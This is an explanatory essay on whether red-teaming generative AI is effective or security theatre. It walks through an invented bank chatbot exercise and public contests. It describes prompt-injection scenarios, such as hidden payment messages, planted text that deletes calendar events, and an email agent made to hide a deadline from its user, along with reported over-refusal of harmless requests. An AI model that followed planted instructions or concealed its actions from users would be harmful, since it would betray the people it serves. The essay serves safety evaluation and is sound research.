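# Is red-teaming for generative AI an effective safety practice or mainly reassurance?

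## What is AI red-teaming, and what would make it theatre?

AI red-teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. The attackers work with the owner's permission. They may try to get weapon-making advice out of a chatbot, trick an AI assistant into leaking its user's email, or write to it as a person in distress would and see how it responds. The practice spread with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code, and has reached public policy. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) counted eight mentions of red-teaming in US President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

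Developers and governments cite red-teaming as a reason to think a system is safe enough to release. Some researchers, including Feffer and colleagues, respond that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to security theatre, a show of safety in place of actual safety. To judge between these views, we need to know what red teams do and what would make their work theatre.

### From war games to chatbots

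Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red-teaming, instead dates the term to the 1960s and says the red comes from the Soviet Red Army. He traces the role itself to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who had to find damaging facts about candidates for sainthood.

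A red team's role matters more than the colour in its name. An organisation appoints somebody to argue against it because, in Zenko's words, "You can't grade your own homework." But he complained that clients often drew the scope so narrowly that the test was pointless, or somebody tipped off the staff beforehand. He was talking about computer networks, where the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, had introduced red teams in the 1980s.

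Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

The computer-security practice of finding and fixing flaws gives less assurance about a chatbot than about a web server. A flaw in ordinary software is usually a specific mistake that a small change to the code removes. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many flaws in AI models have no known fix. They give the example of images doctored to fool image classifiers, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress against them. No one can inspect a model and see why it failed. And because a model's outputs vary by chance, the same attack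 may work on one try and fail on the next.

### One exercise, from threat model to fix

In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for common guidance, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025). Companies have meanwhile developed their own procedures, which follow roughly the same sequence, illustrated below with an invented case.

A bank wants a chatbot in its app. It licenses a language model from a developer, writes instructions for it, and connects it to each customer's transaction list so it can answer questions about payments. The chatbot can also move money between a customer's own accounts, which makes it an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as browsing, running code or sending messages.

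The bank must decide what it is testing. A test of the bare model, without added protections, shows what the model is capable of. A test of the safeguards shows how well they work. A safeguard is anything that stops or limits harmful output or action, such as refusal training (teaching the model to decline certain requests), a filter, or account monitoring. A test of the whole product also covers the app, the login and the databases. Results from one kind of test do not carry over to another. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. A model without safeguards behaves differently from what customers will meet, but only the released product has every protection in place, and by then the public is already using it. Microsoft's testers once found a serious security flaw in a video-processing product that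 they could not have found by chatting with the model, because it was in an outdated piece of conventional software. The bank chooses to test the whole product and records the version, since the developer may change the model next month.

The next step is to write a threat model, a statement of who might attack or be harmed, with what means and to what end. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise working backwards from the damage. The bank worries about a swindler who has an ordinary account and no inside help, and who wants the chatbot to give other customers a false telephone number for the bank. It also worries about a customer with no bad intent who asks about an overdraft fee and is promised a refund that the bank does not offer. Microsoft's team also tests by acting as such innocent users, and thinks a harmful answer is probably worse when nobody was trying to provoke it.

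The bank recruits two of its own fraud investigators and an outside security firm. Together they agree on rules of engagement, a practice that Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to adopt from computer security. The testers may use only dummy accounts, a named person will receive the findings, and the bank must respond by a set date.

The testers begin with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. One tester looks for a universal jailbreak, a reusable input that works on most harmful requests in a domain (testers set the exact threshold differently), and does not find one. Another tries prompt injection, which means trying to turn an AI agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. A swindler could use this method, because anybody can send a customer a penny with a message attached, and the chatbot reads the message when the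 customer asks about the payment.

Somebody then has to judge the outputs. Suppose they find that 30 of 200 planted messages led the chatbot to show the false number. The attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour, is then 15 per cent. The refund promises are harder to score, because a vague offer to look into the matter may or may not count as a promise. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models can do the scoring cheaply when the question is simple, but less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine.

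The testers hand over a written report but do not fix anything themselves. Microsoft divides the work the same way, with its red team only identifying risks and product teams developing the fixes. The bank's engineers install a classifier, a separate, usually smaller, model that screens requests, reasoning or answers and can block them. When they rerun the same 200 messages, 2 succeed (1 per cent). The testers then spend an afternoon studying what the classifier lets through and write 200 new messages, of which 18 succeed (9 per cent). This is an adaptive attack, one that the attacker revises according to how the target responds. It matches the threat model better than the rerun does, because a swindler would also revise. The engineers stop relying on filtering alone and prevent the chatbot from reading payment messages at all.

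They test again and plan to repeat the exercise after each update. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI in real use, recommends these periodic rounds to learn whether an update has introduced new vulnerabilities or weakened an earlier fix.

The outside firm has spent two days trying to read one customer's transactions from another customer's account, without success. This is a clean result, meaning that the test did not find the failure being tested for. The bank can now show that result to other people. Its supplier may have published a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model before release. The bank's regulator may ask for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

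### Who does the attacking

The bank used subject experts. They usually get more time than other testers, sometimes get a version of the model without its guardrails, and can tell a dangerous answer in their field from one that merely looks alarming. What they examine depends on whom the organiser invited. OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own when it tested the language model GPT-4. It was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias when it tested the image generator DALL-E 3.

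Crowds can produce many attacks. In one exercise, Anthropic paid online workers to attack an early version of its Claude model and released the resulting 38,961 attacks for others to use. But organisers pay crowds by the task or limit their time, and Feffer and colleagues found that some workers kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Harder kinds may go untested.

Automated attackers are programs, often language models themselves, that write attacks, send them and score the replies. They can estimate how likely an attack is to cause a failure by repeating it more times than a human would have the patience for. Their weakness is the scoring. A scorer trained to recognise offensive text from an existing collection of insults will miss kinds of offence that the collection lacks. Developers often combine people and programs. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many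 more prompts like the ones human testers had written.

Open competitions let anyone take part, for prizes or reputation, so they reach people no developer would have thought to recruit. Feffer and colleagues group attendees of live events with paid crowds, which is reasonable when both have equally little time. But a contest that runs for months and pays well is different, because it may draw specialists.

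### Three jobs under one name

In the bank's case, the testers found a flaw, the engineers improved the product, and the paperwork provided assurance, which is evidence offered to others that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People call all of this red-teaming. OpenAI's list of purposes, set out by Ahmad and colleagues, also combines these jobs. It includes discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, and independent assessment, which they value because it strengthens trust in the results.

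Red-teaming can find flaws and also lead to fixes. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted, and OpenAI used their recordings to build both a safeguard and a repeatable test. But finding flaws doesn't make a system safer if nobody fixes them. Before 11 September 2001, a red team at the US Federal Aviation Administration warned of critical security shortcomings, and the people in charge did not act on the warning, according to a 2017 NDU Press review of Zenko's book.

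Finding flaws can also conflict with giving assurance. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses. This seems right, because an engineer who expects a grade has a reason not to show the testers the part that worries her.

### What security theatre means

The phrase "security theater" comes from the American security technologist Bruce Schneier, and TechTarget's *What is security theater?* traces it to his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) calls it "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) applies the phrase to measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". His examples include guards who check photo identity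 cards in office lobbies, and the National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns in American airports after the 2001 attacks.

The earlier wording is about purpose and the later one about effect. Effect is more useful to examine, because outsiders seldom know why a company ran a test, and the company may have had several reasons. But "without doing anything" is too strict, since almost any test does a little good and so almost none would count as theatre. A workable definition, close to Schneier's own reasoning in 2007, is that security theatre makes people feel safer without making them correspondingly safer, which would include a measure that helps slightly but reassures people a great deal.

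Schneier thinks reassurance can be legitimate. Hospitals put electronic tags on newborn babies to prevent abduction, of which he counted about 233 cases in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000 births. The tags mostly calm the parents, and he approves because the parents were more frightened than the risk warranted. This defence depends on knowing the actual risk, as we do for abductions. Nobody has a comparable rate for the chance that a newly released model helps someone build a weapon, so nobody can tell whether a comforting system card brings public fear into line with the danger or leaves people far less worried than they should be. A developer who wants to reassure people about that risk has to rely on the quality of the testing.

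### How to tell

Four questions can decide whether a given exercise is theatre.

1. Does it find flaws that matter?
2. Can it fail a system?
3. Do its findings change anything?
4. Do the public claims match the evidence?

A flaw matters if it could realistically harm someone or make it easier for someone to do harm. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that much jailbreak research is done without checking whether the attacker could have found the same material with a web search. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the relevant measure marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies.

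A system can fail a red-teaming exercise only if some result would stop or delay its release. If no result would, the exercise plays no part in the release decision. It helps a great deal if somebody writes down the result that would stop or delay the release beforehand. Feffer and colleagues, in their question bank for organisers, ask for a threshold of acceptable risk before the attacks begin. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for a developer, concede that red-teaming needs thresholds set from outside and some way to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers.

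To judge whether red-teaming leads to change, one can check whether a named person is responsible for fixing each flaw and whether someone tests again after the fix. Without this loop of fixing and retesting, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise", according to Majumdar and colleagues.

Whether a claim matches the evidence depends mostly on which version the team tested, what access it had, how long it spent, and which threat model it used. If the bank had stopped after installing its classifier and advertised a 1 per cent success rate, the figure would have been accurate for 200 old messages but badly misleading about a swindler who can write new ones.

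A red-teaming exercise can be useful for fixing flaws but not for assurance, or the reverse. Suppose the bank repairs everything its testers found and then tells customers that independent experts have proved the chatbot safe. The exercise was good engineering, but as assurance it is theatre, because a few people's work on one version cannot support that claim. A repeat round that finds nothing new is of little use to anyone hunting flaws, but it may support a modest statement to the regulator that the old attack no longer works on the current version.

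## Why do critics call it theatre, and does the charge fit what developers publish now?

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University make the most detailed version of the theatre charge. They wanted to know whether red-teaming was defined clearly enough to base regulation on, so they studied six exercises, mostly by AI companies, classified 104 research papers, and read the advice that companies, campaigners and members of the public had sent to the US government.

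The government wanted advice because President Biden's executive order had told the Secretary of Commerce to draw up red-teaming procedures for developers to follow. The order defined red-teaming as a search for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". Dedicated teams would usually do the testing, and the flaws could range from discriminatory outputs to ways of misusing the system. Feffer and colleagues thought this definition too vague to base procedures on, because it didn't specify who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should have, what should happen to the findings, or whether red-teaming was enough on its own. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, so the definition is no longer in force.

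### Six exercises with little in common

Feffer and colleagues found their six cases by searching for reports and news stories. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, and OpenAI tested GPT-4. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested the language model Gopher. Two cases involved the first two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and the sixth was the 2023 DEF CON event.

Red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, the access testers had and the time allowed. Anthropic looked for threats to national security in Claude 2, but testers were more often asked to find "harmful" behaviour of any kind. Some of Microsoft's early work was an open-ended exploration of what the underlying model could do, with little attempt to break it. DeepMind used language models to attack a language model, which usually requires full access to the target's internal parameters, while visitors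 to DEF CON could only type messages and read the replies. Two developers said they tested for six or seven months before release, whereas paid crowds and DEF CON visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task.

All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. Developers proposed fixes, some only theoretical. They often didn't say which fixes they had made to a public model, and they had no standard way to report how much the fixes had helped. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises.

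The absence of a single cancelled release is weak evidence that red-teaming is theatre. A developer that repairs a flaw in time has no need to cancel, and a model that a company quietly dropped after a bad test would probably not have appeared in the news stories that Feffer and colleagues searched. The missing information about fixes is more serious, because outsiders could not tell a repaired model from an unrepaired one. Feffer and colleagues also report that, in every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which counts against the theatre charge.

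### A word with many meanings

The research papers were just as varied. In 20 of them, people wrote and judged the attacks by hand. Another 42 combined people with AI, typically by having a language model write the attacks. In 14, a program altered an input step by step until the model failed, and in 28, the attacks targeted a particular part of the model or its training. Some researchers assumed an attacker who can only send the model messages, while others assumed one who can tamper with its training data.

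Feffer and colleagues sorted the same papers by type of risk. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what counts as harm or how bad it is, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if nearly everyone agrees, as with leaking private data. They counted 69 papers on dissentive risks alone, 19 on consentive risks alone, 14 on both and 2 on neither. They conclude that researchers have put too much effort into behaviour that may be acceptable in some settings. They say one result is that models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about buying a can of Coke.

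This is the weakest part of their argument. They list bomb-making instructions among the dissentive risks because some people may find an answer acceptable in context. But people who disagree about which answers are acceptable can still agree that the worst ones are very dangerous. Counting papers can't establish how much attention such a risk deserves.

In their advice to NIST, the US standards agency, companies and civil society organisations both asked for a clearer definition of red-teaming. Google complained that people used the word as a "catch-all" for many kinds of safety testing. The two groups disagreed about external red-teaming. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend it only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and did not explain how anyone would judge feasibility. It also argued that developers need not publish many of the vulnerabilities they find, unless users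 have to act or somebody has already exploited the flaw to harm them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked for independent red-teaming and for tools to help outsiders do it. The companies' caution contrasts with a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, in which 98 per cent of respondents from leading AI laboratories agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

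In "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", Feffer and colleagues object to the way people present red-teaming in public. They say that presenting it as "a panacea for every possible risk" comes close to security theatre, and that it does more to calm regulators than to offer them a concrete solution. They allow in their conclusion that companies may be using red-teaming and other methods effectively in private. They also warn that red-teaming could shrink to an approval stamp, where a company announces that it has red-teamed a model but gives no details of what it found or fixed.

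The critics used only public evidence, and they say that companies may run tests they never disclose. The charge is therefore about what companies tell other people, and a company can answer it only by publishing better evidence, however good its private work is.

### The model and everything around it

A second criticism is that red-teaming finds only the kinds of flaw it is suited to finding. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and on fieldwork at DEF CON, where the organisers set 21 challenges on eight language models. Participants had to extract a hidden credit card number, for example, or get a model to claim that it was a licensed therapist. More than 2,200 people took part, and judges accepted about half of all submissions as real vulnerabilities. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000 attempts,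 and over a thousand of them worked.

Few computer security exercises had been as open to the public as this one. But because the organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, nobody could discover a kind of failure they had not already thought of. Some participants said this was not red-teaming at all.

Friedler and colleagues conclude that red-teaming works well when everyone can recognise a failure, such as a model revealing a credit card number. It works badly for qualities such as fairness, because testers may disagree over whether a troubling answer is unfair. They also warn against using red-teaming as a seal of approval, since testers can only vouch for the interactions they tried. They recommend combining it with external audits, public consultation and impact assessments, which examine how a system will affect people. Before testing starts, an organisation should also have staff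 and money set aside to repair the flaws that testers find.

Their account of red-teaming's limits is convincing. Their claim that other methods are better at finding harms that depend on social context is plausible but less well supported, because they give no case in which an impact assessment caught something that a red team had missed. They also don't oppose red-teaming. Data & Society, the research institute that published their brief, later described it as an "early and promising" approach in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*.

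Critics also complain about secrecy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues write in *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (2024) that AI providers present red-teaming as proof of their public responsibility, while the public knows "precious little" about how anyone does it.

Majumdar and colleagues think that red-teaming has lost most of its original purpose. Military red teams challenged a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly attack an existing model and look for faults only in the model. Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. In later stages, it would look beyond a model's immediate outputs to slower effects, such as changes in how users behave or in people's jobs. At retirement, it would ask what happens to the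 stored data and to people who still depend on the system.

This would have helped the bank in the earlier example. Someone who challenged the design at the start might have asked why the chatbot needed to read payment messages at all.

But this proposal is hard to reconcile with the other two criticisms. Feffer and colleagues complain that the term "red-teaming" already covers too much, and Friedler and colleagues find that the method works best on sharply defined flaws. If a red team is also responsible for effects on the workforce, it's hard to say what would count as failing the test. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their scheme would be difficult to coordinate. They may also overstate how narrow the practice has become, since Microsoft's testers, for example, have found a serious flaw in the ordinary software around a model. These objections don't undermine their best point, which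 is that a company that tests only the model has no grounds to make claims about the product.

### What practitioners reply

People who do this work accept most of these limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together speakers from Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. CSET's *What's Next for AI Red-Teaming* reports that the speakers explained how red-teaming fits into a broader set of tests, and it calls the method "far from a silver bullet". CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* recommends treating a result as a snapshot of what could happen under particular conditions, not as an assurance of safety. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, an article in Tech Policy Press, goes further and argues that the real question is where red-teaming belongs among audits, impact assessments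 and incident reports, not whether it is worthwhile.

On this view, faulting red-teaming for not guaranteeing safety is like faulting a smoke alarm for not putting out fires. That is a fair defence of the testers, but it doesn't cover a company that tells a conference red-teaming is one tool among several and then cites it as proof of safety when launching a product. Whether companies do this depends on what they publish with their models.

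### Putting the question bank to current documents

Feffer and colleagues ended their paper with a list of questions for organisers, divided into three phases. Before an exercise, the organiser should name the version of the model, the safeguards already in place, the threat model, the criteria for success and the members of the team. During it, the organiser should record the testers' time, computing power, instructions and access. Afterwards, the organiser should report the results, the cost, who is responsible for each fix and how somebody will check that it works. They offered the list as a starting point for discussion, but a reader can also use it to examine a system card.

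Four developers' documents from 2026 show how much the answers vary. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* dates from April, and the model card in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* dates from July. In September, OpenAI described its testing of GPT-6 Astra in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* and *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The table lists statements relevant to the main questions. Developers often spread their safety reporting over several documents, so a dash does not mean that the developer did nothing.

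| Question | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.6 Flash | xAI: Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | People who use jailbreaks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, with special attention to high-risk accounts | People who seek risky cybersecurity help that could serve attack or defence | Refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for its safety policies | Harmful requests with jailbreaks; prompt injection against agents |
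| Testers and access | Internal and external testers; automated attackers | Internal suite of cyber capability tests | Automated evaluations | Internal set of jailbreak templates; outside evaluators with an early version of the model |
| Success criterion | Share of jailbreak requests that the model refuses | Performance compared with Claude Mythos 5 | Rise or fall in score | Whether a jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the model previously refused |
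| Results | 91.5% refused, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber capability equal to or above that of Mythos 5 | Automated scores, which Google says are not red-teaming results | Almost all harmful requests refused in chat |
| Fixes | New training, stricter refusals for high-risk accounts, reruns of earlier jailbreaks | Same blocks as on Fable 5, with some searching for vulnerabilities now allowed | – | – |

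OpenAI's account comes closest to answering the questions in the question bank. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, then attacked the model again with its newest automated attackers. As with the bank's chatbot, the second step is more informative. Outsiders who read about the six exercises of 2022 and 2023 mostly could not tell whether anyone had retested after a fix.

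On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41 per cent of requests, while the newer model, Astra, failed to refuse 8.5 per cent. This supports the claim that Astra resists such attacks better, but the figures are not estimates of how often a real attacker would succeed. OpenAI chose the requests, and it lists refusals as only one layer of protection, backed by classifiers and the detection of abusive accounts. A real attacker would have to get past those too, but could also write attacks that OpenAI's set lacks.

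Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a useful test for such documents. An outside reader should be able to follow the developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. OpenAI's figure lets the reader follow the first steps. To assess the remaining risk, the reader would have to know whether the 8.5 per cent includes anything that would have helped a capable attacker.

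xAI states a clear criterion for success, which many of the exercises in the earlier period lacked. But its claim goes further than its test. xAI reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, "even under adversarial attack". The attacks on the underlying model were ready-made templates that fit into a single message, so they were not adaptive. xAI's outside evaluators may have revised their attacks as they went, as their work included red-teaming the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers. They had an early version of the model, however. Early access gives a developer time to make repairs before launch, but someone then has to show that the findings still hold for the version the public gets.

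The entries for Anthropic concern capability and the aims of its safeguards, so they are not red-teaming results. Anthropic has published far more about red-teaming elsewhere. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven developers disclosed about dangerous capabilities. For Claude 4 Opus, it counted more than ten evaluations on biological and chemical weapons, which filled 16 pages of the system card. They included red-teaming by experts from a named outside firm, Deloitte, and comparisons with humans and other AI models. For DeepSeek's R1 model, the institute found no disclosure on those weapons.

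In its card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind states that the scores come from automated evaluations and not from red-teaming, which is more honest than calling every test a red team. But it refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the approach to evaluation, the safety policies and the known limitations. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, the full results of its tests for severe risks are in separate safety reports. One of these, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), describes a framework that covers weapons information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. A customer who wants to know how anyone attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash may have to piece the answer together from documents about other models.

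In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also relies on its assessment of an earlier model. It reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, meaning the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. It also reports finding no new alignment concerns in Opus 5. Relying on an earlier model makes sense for risks that grow with capability, but it wouldn't work for jailbreaks, because a less capable model can be easier to trick. That is why the first item in the question bank is the model's version.

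### What has changed since 2024

Publication has become more regular, at least at Google. Fortune (2025) reported that the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a system card, and that critics said this broke promises made to the US government and at an international summit. When a card appeared, Bankston, a governance expert, told Fortune that it lacked details of red-teaming. He suggested that Google either had not finished its tests or was withholding the results until the model's full release. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists 16 cards for Gemini models dated 2026.

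The theatre charge therefore fits some current statements much better than others. OpenAI's claim that Astra is more robust than its predecessor is modest, and a before-and-after comparison is the right kind of evidence for it. The claim is much narrower than saying red-teaming can cure every risk. The charge fits better where a company mentions red-teaming but gives readers nothing to check. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents at MIT, records Google's statement that "external raters" help red-team the Gemini app, and notes that Google does not name them. The statement may well be true, but readers can't learn from it what the raters tried or whether they found anything.

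A refusal rate makes it easier to see progress from one model to the next, but it can't replace examples like those that came with half of the six earlier cases. An outsider needs to see an answer, or at least a careful description of one, to judge how dangerous it was. But developers have a good reason to withhold the worst answers, which could inspire attackers.

Developers have less reason to withhold the hours and money spent on red-teaming. A program that runs through a fixed list in an afternoon and a team of specialists who work for three months could both report that a model refused 91.5 per cent of their requests, but the second result would deserve much more trust. Feffer and colleagues found no complete account of spending for any of their six cases, even though publishing the sum seemed to carry little risk. They also want developers to name the significant risks that testers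 knowingly left out. Such a list might show an attacker where to start, but without it a hospital or a school can't tell whether anyone tested for the harms it worries about.

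## Does red-teaming find flaws that matter?

Microsoft's account of its red team's work and the reports on a series of public contests give more detail about individual flaws than system cards usually do. The contest organisers published which models failed, how often and under what rules.

### Microsoft's hundred products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five parts of each finding: the model or application under test; the actor the testers imitate, such as a scammer or an ordinary customer; the methods the actor uses; the weakness that lets those methods work; and the impact, such as stolen data or content that encourages self-harm. Separating weakness from impact helps because the same weakness can be minor in one product and serious in another. A model used for creative writing can do much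 less damage than the same model summarising patient records.

Most developers also run benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that make models easy to compare. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. Their team worried that newer models might be unusually persuasive, so it connected a jailbroken model to speech software and produced a system that could try to defraud someone in a spoken conversation. In another operation, a model that accepts both text and pictures usually refused illegal requests made in text, but its image input was much easier to exploit. A benchmark of only written questions would have missed that. However, Microsoft did not run benchmarks and red teams on the same products and count what each one caught, so the argument rests on how benchmarks are built.

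Two of the case studies had very different consequences. In one, the video-processing product had an outdated software component with a well-known type of flaw. An attacker could have uploaded a doctored video to reach the service's internal resources and gain privileges there. The product's engineers fixed the flaw by updating the component and moving it to an isolated environment with no network access.

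In the other case, testers talked to a chatbot as people in distress who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. The work led to draft guidelines for future testers, which Microsoft was writing with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines give examples of acceptable and risky replies and rank the possible harms by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no change to the chatbot itself. An engineer can check that a doctored video no longer works by resending it, but confirming that a chatbot now treats grieving people well is much harder.

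Microsoft chose which five cases to publish, and it reports a repair for only one of them, the video product. It also doesn't say how many of the findings across the 100 products were serious. The account is good evidence that red teams can find dangerous flaws that testing the model alone would miss, but it is little help in estimating how often they do.

### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

Public contests supply the numbers that Microsoft's account lacks. Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models, held a month-long contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, with a prize pool of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

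The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, rules for it, and something the contestant had to make it do. In one, the contestant had to get a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. In another, the contestant had to get a calendar assistant to delete all of its user's events for the year, using text planted in a listing of local events. The tools were simulated, so no real data was exposed or deleted.

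Each scenario had written criteria for success. A program checked whether the agent had taken a specified action, and three language models voted on criteria that called for judgement. A contestant who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to a stronger model, and then to a person at the Institute.

Appeals corrected only wrongful rejections, because contestants who had wrongly won had no reason to appeal. Zou and colleagues read some of the winning entries and found several that should have failed. One task was to make an agent speak French, which its rules forbade, and a contestant passed by getting it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Another task was to make a sales agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, and a contestant passed by misleading it about the insulin's strength, which made the price appear fair. That entry broke the contest's rules, although a real patient would still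 have been overcharged. Zou and colleagues do not estimate how many of the 62,000 successes were false.

Every model failed repeatedly, but the difference between attack types is more useful to anyone building an agent. Prompt injection succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks made by talking to the agent directly. A user may fall victim to prompt injection just by asking an assistant to read a web page.

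Zou and colleagues then replayed successful attacks on models they weren't designed for. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models usually beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack, reused with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58 per cent of the scenarios on one of Google's Gemini models and in 33 per cent on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also selected 4,700 attacks with a stricter judge and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. Most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten tries. That result is less surprising because every one of those attacks had already worked on at least one model, but it does mean a company can't count on avoiding a known attack by switching suppliers.

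### The rounds that followed

Gray Swan ran a second, harder contest on agents in late 2025. This time, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss the deadline. Requiring concealment makes the test more realistic, because a user who notices something odd can often step in.

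Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model scored how well the agent's answer hid them.

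Attacks again often carried over from stronger models to weaker ones, but rarely from weaker to stronger. The researchers replayed 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44 and 81 per cent worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A red team that practises only on weak models will therefore learn little about strong ones.

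The contest made attacking easier than it usually is. Contestants could see the whole conversation before they planted their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked developers to turn off any filters they normally run around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit, but only for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could respond to the agent over several turns might do better.

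The contest has since become a regular event. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty that pays people for reporting flaws in agents as customers would use them. Testing agents this way should show the danger to customers better than testing models without their filters.

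By autumn 2026, attacks from the contests rarely worked against the newest models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks carried over from the arena succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, doubted that this meant the problem was solved. They built an automated attacker out of many AI agents that share notes and scores as they search, and its strongest version still found working attacks on models that had looked robust. Every target did worse as they made the attacker more capable. They tested the Gemini models without their usual surrounding protections, as in Gray Swan's contest.

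Kurakin and colleagues deliberately gave their attacker harmless goals. In one example, a planted instruction makes an assistant that is booking a tutoring session record somebody's vital signs. The researchers wanted to know whether a model follows planted instructions at all, and harmful goals would have made that harder to tell, because a model vulnerable to the attack might still recognise the harm and refuse. This is a sensible way to study the weakness, but the results give little evidence of how much damage an attacker could do. The researchers correctly reply that someone could chain harmless steps into a harmful sequence, but their test scored only one harmless action at a time.

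### People and programs

If a swarm of agents can break models that human attackers rarely break, developers may wonder why they should keep paying human red-teamers. The evidence is unclear because very few studies have tested people and programs on the same targets.

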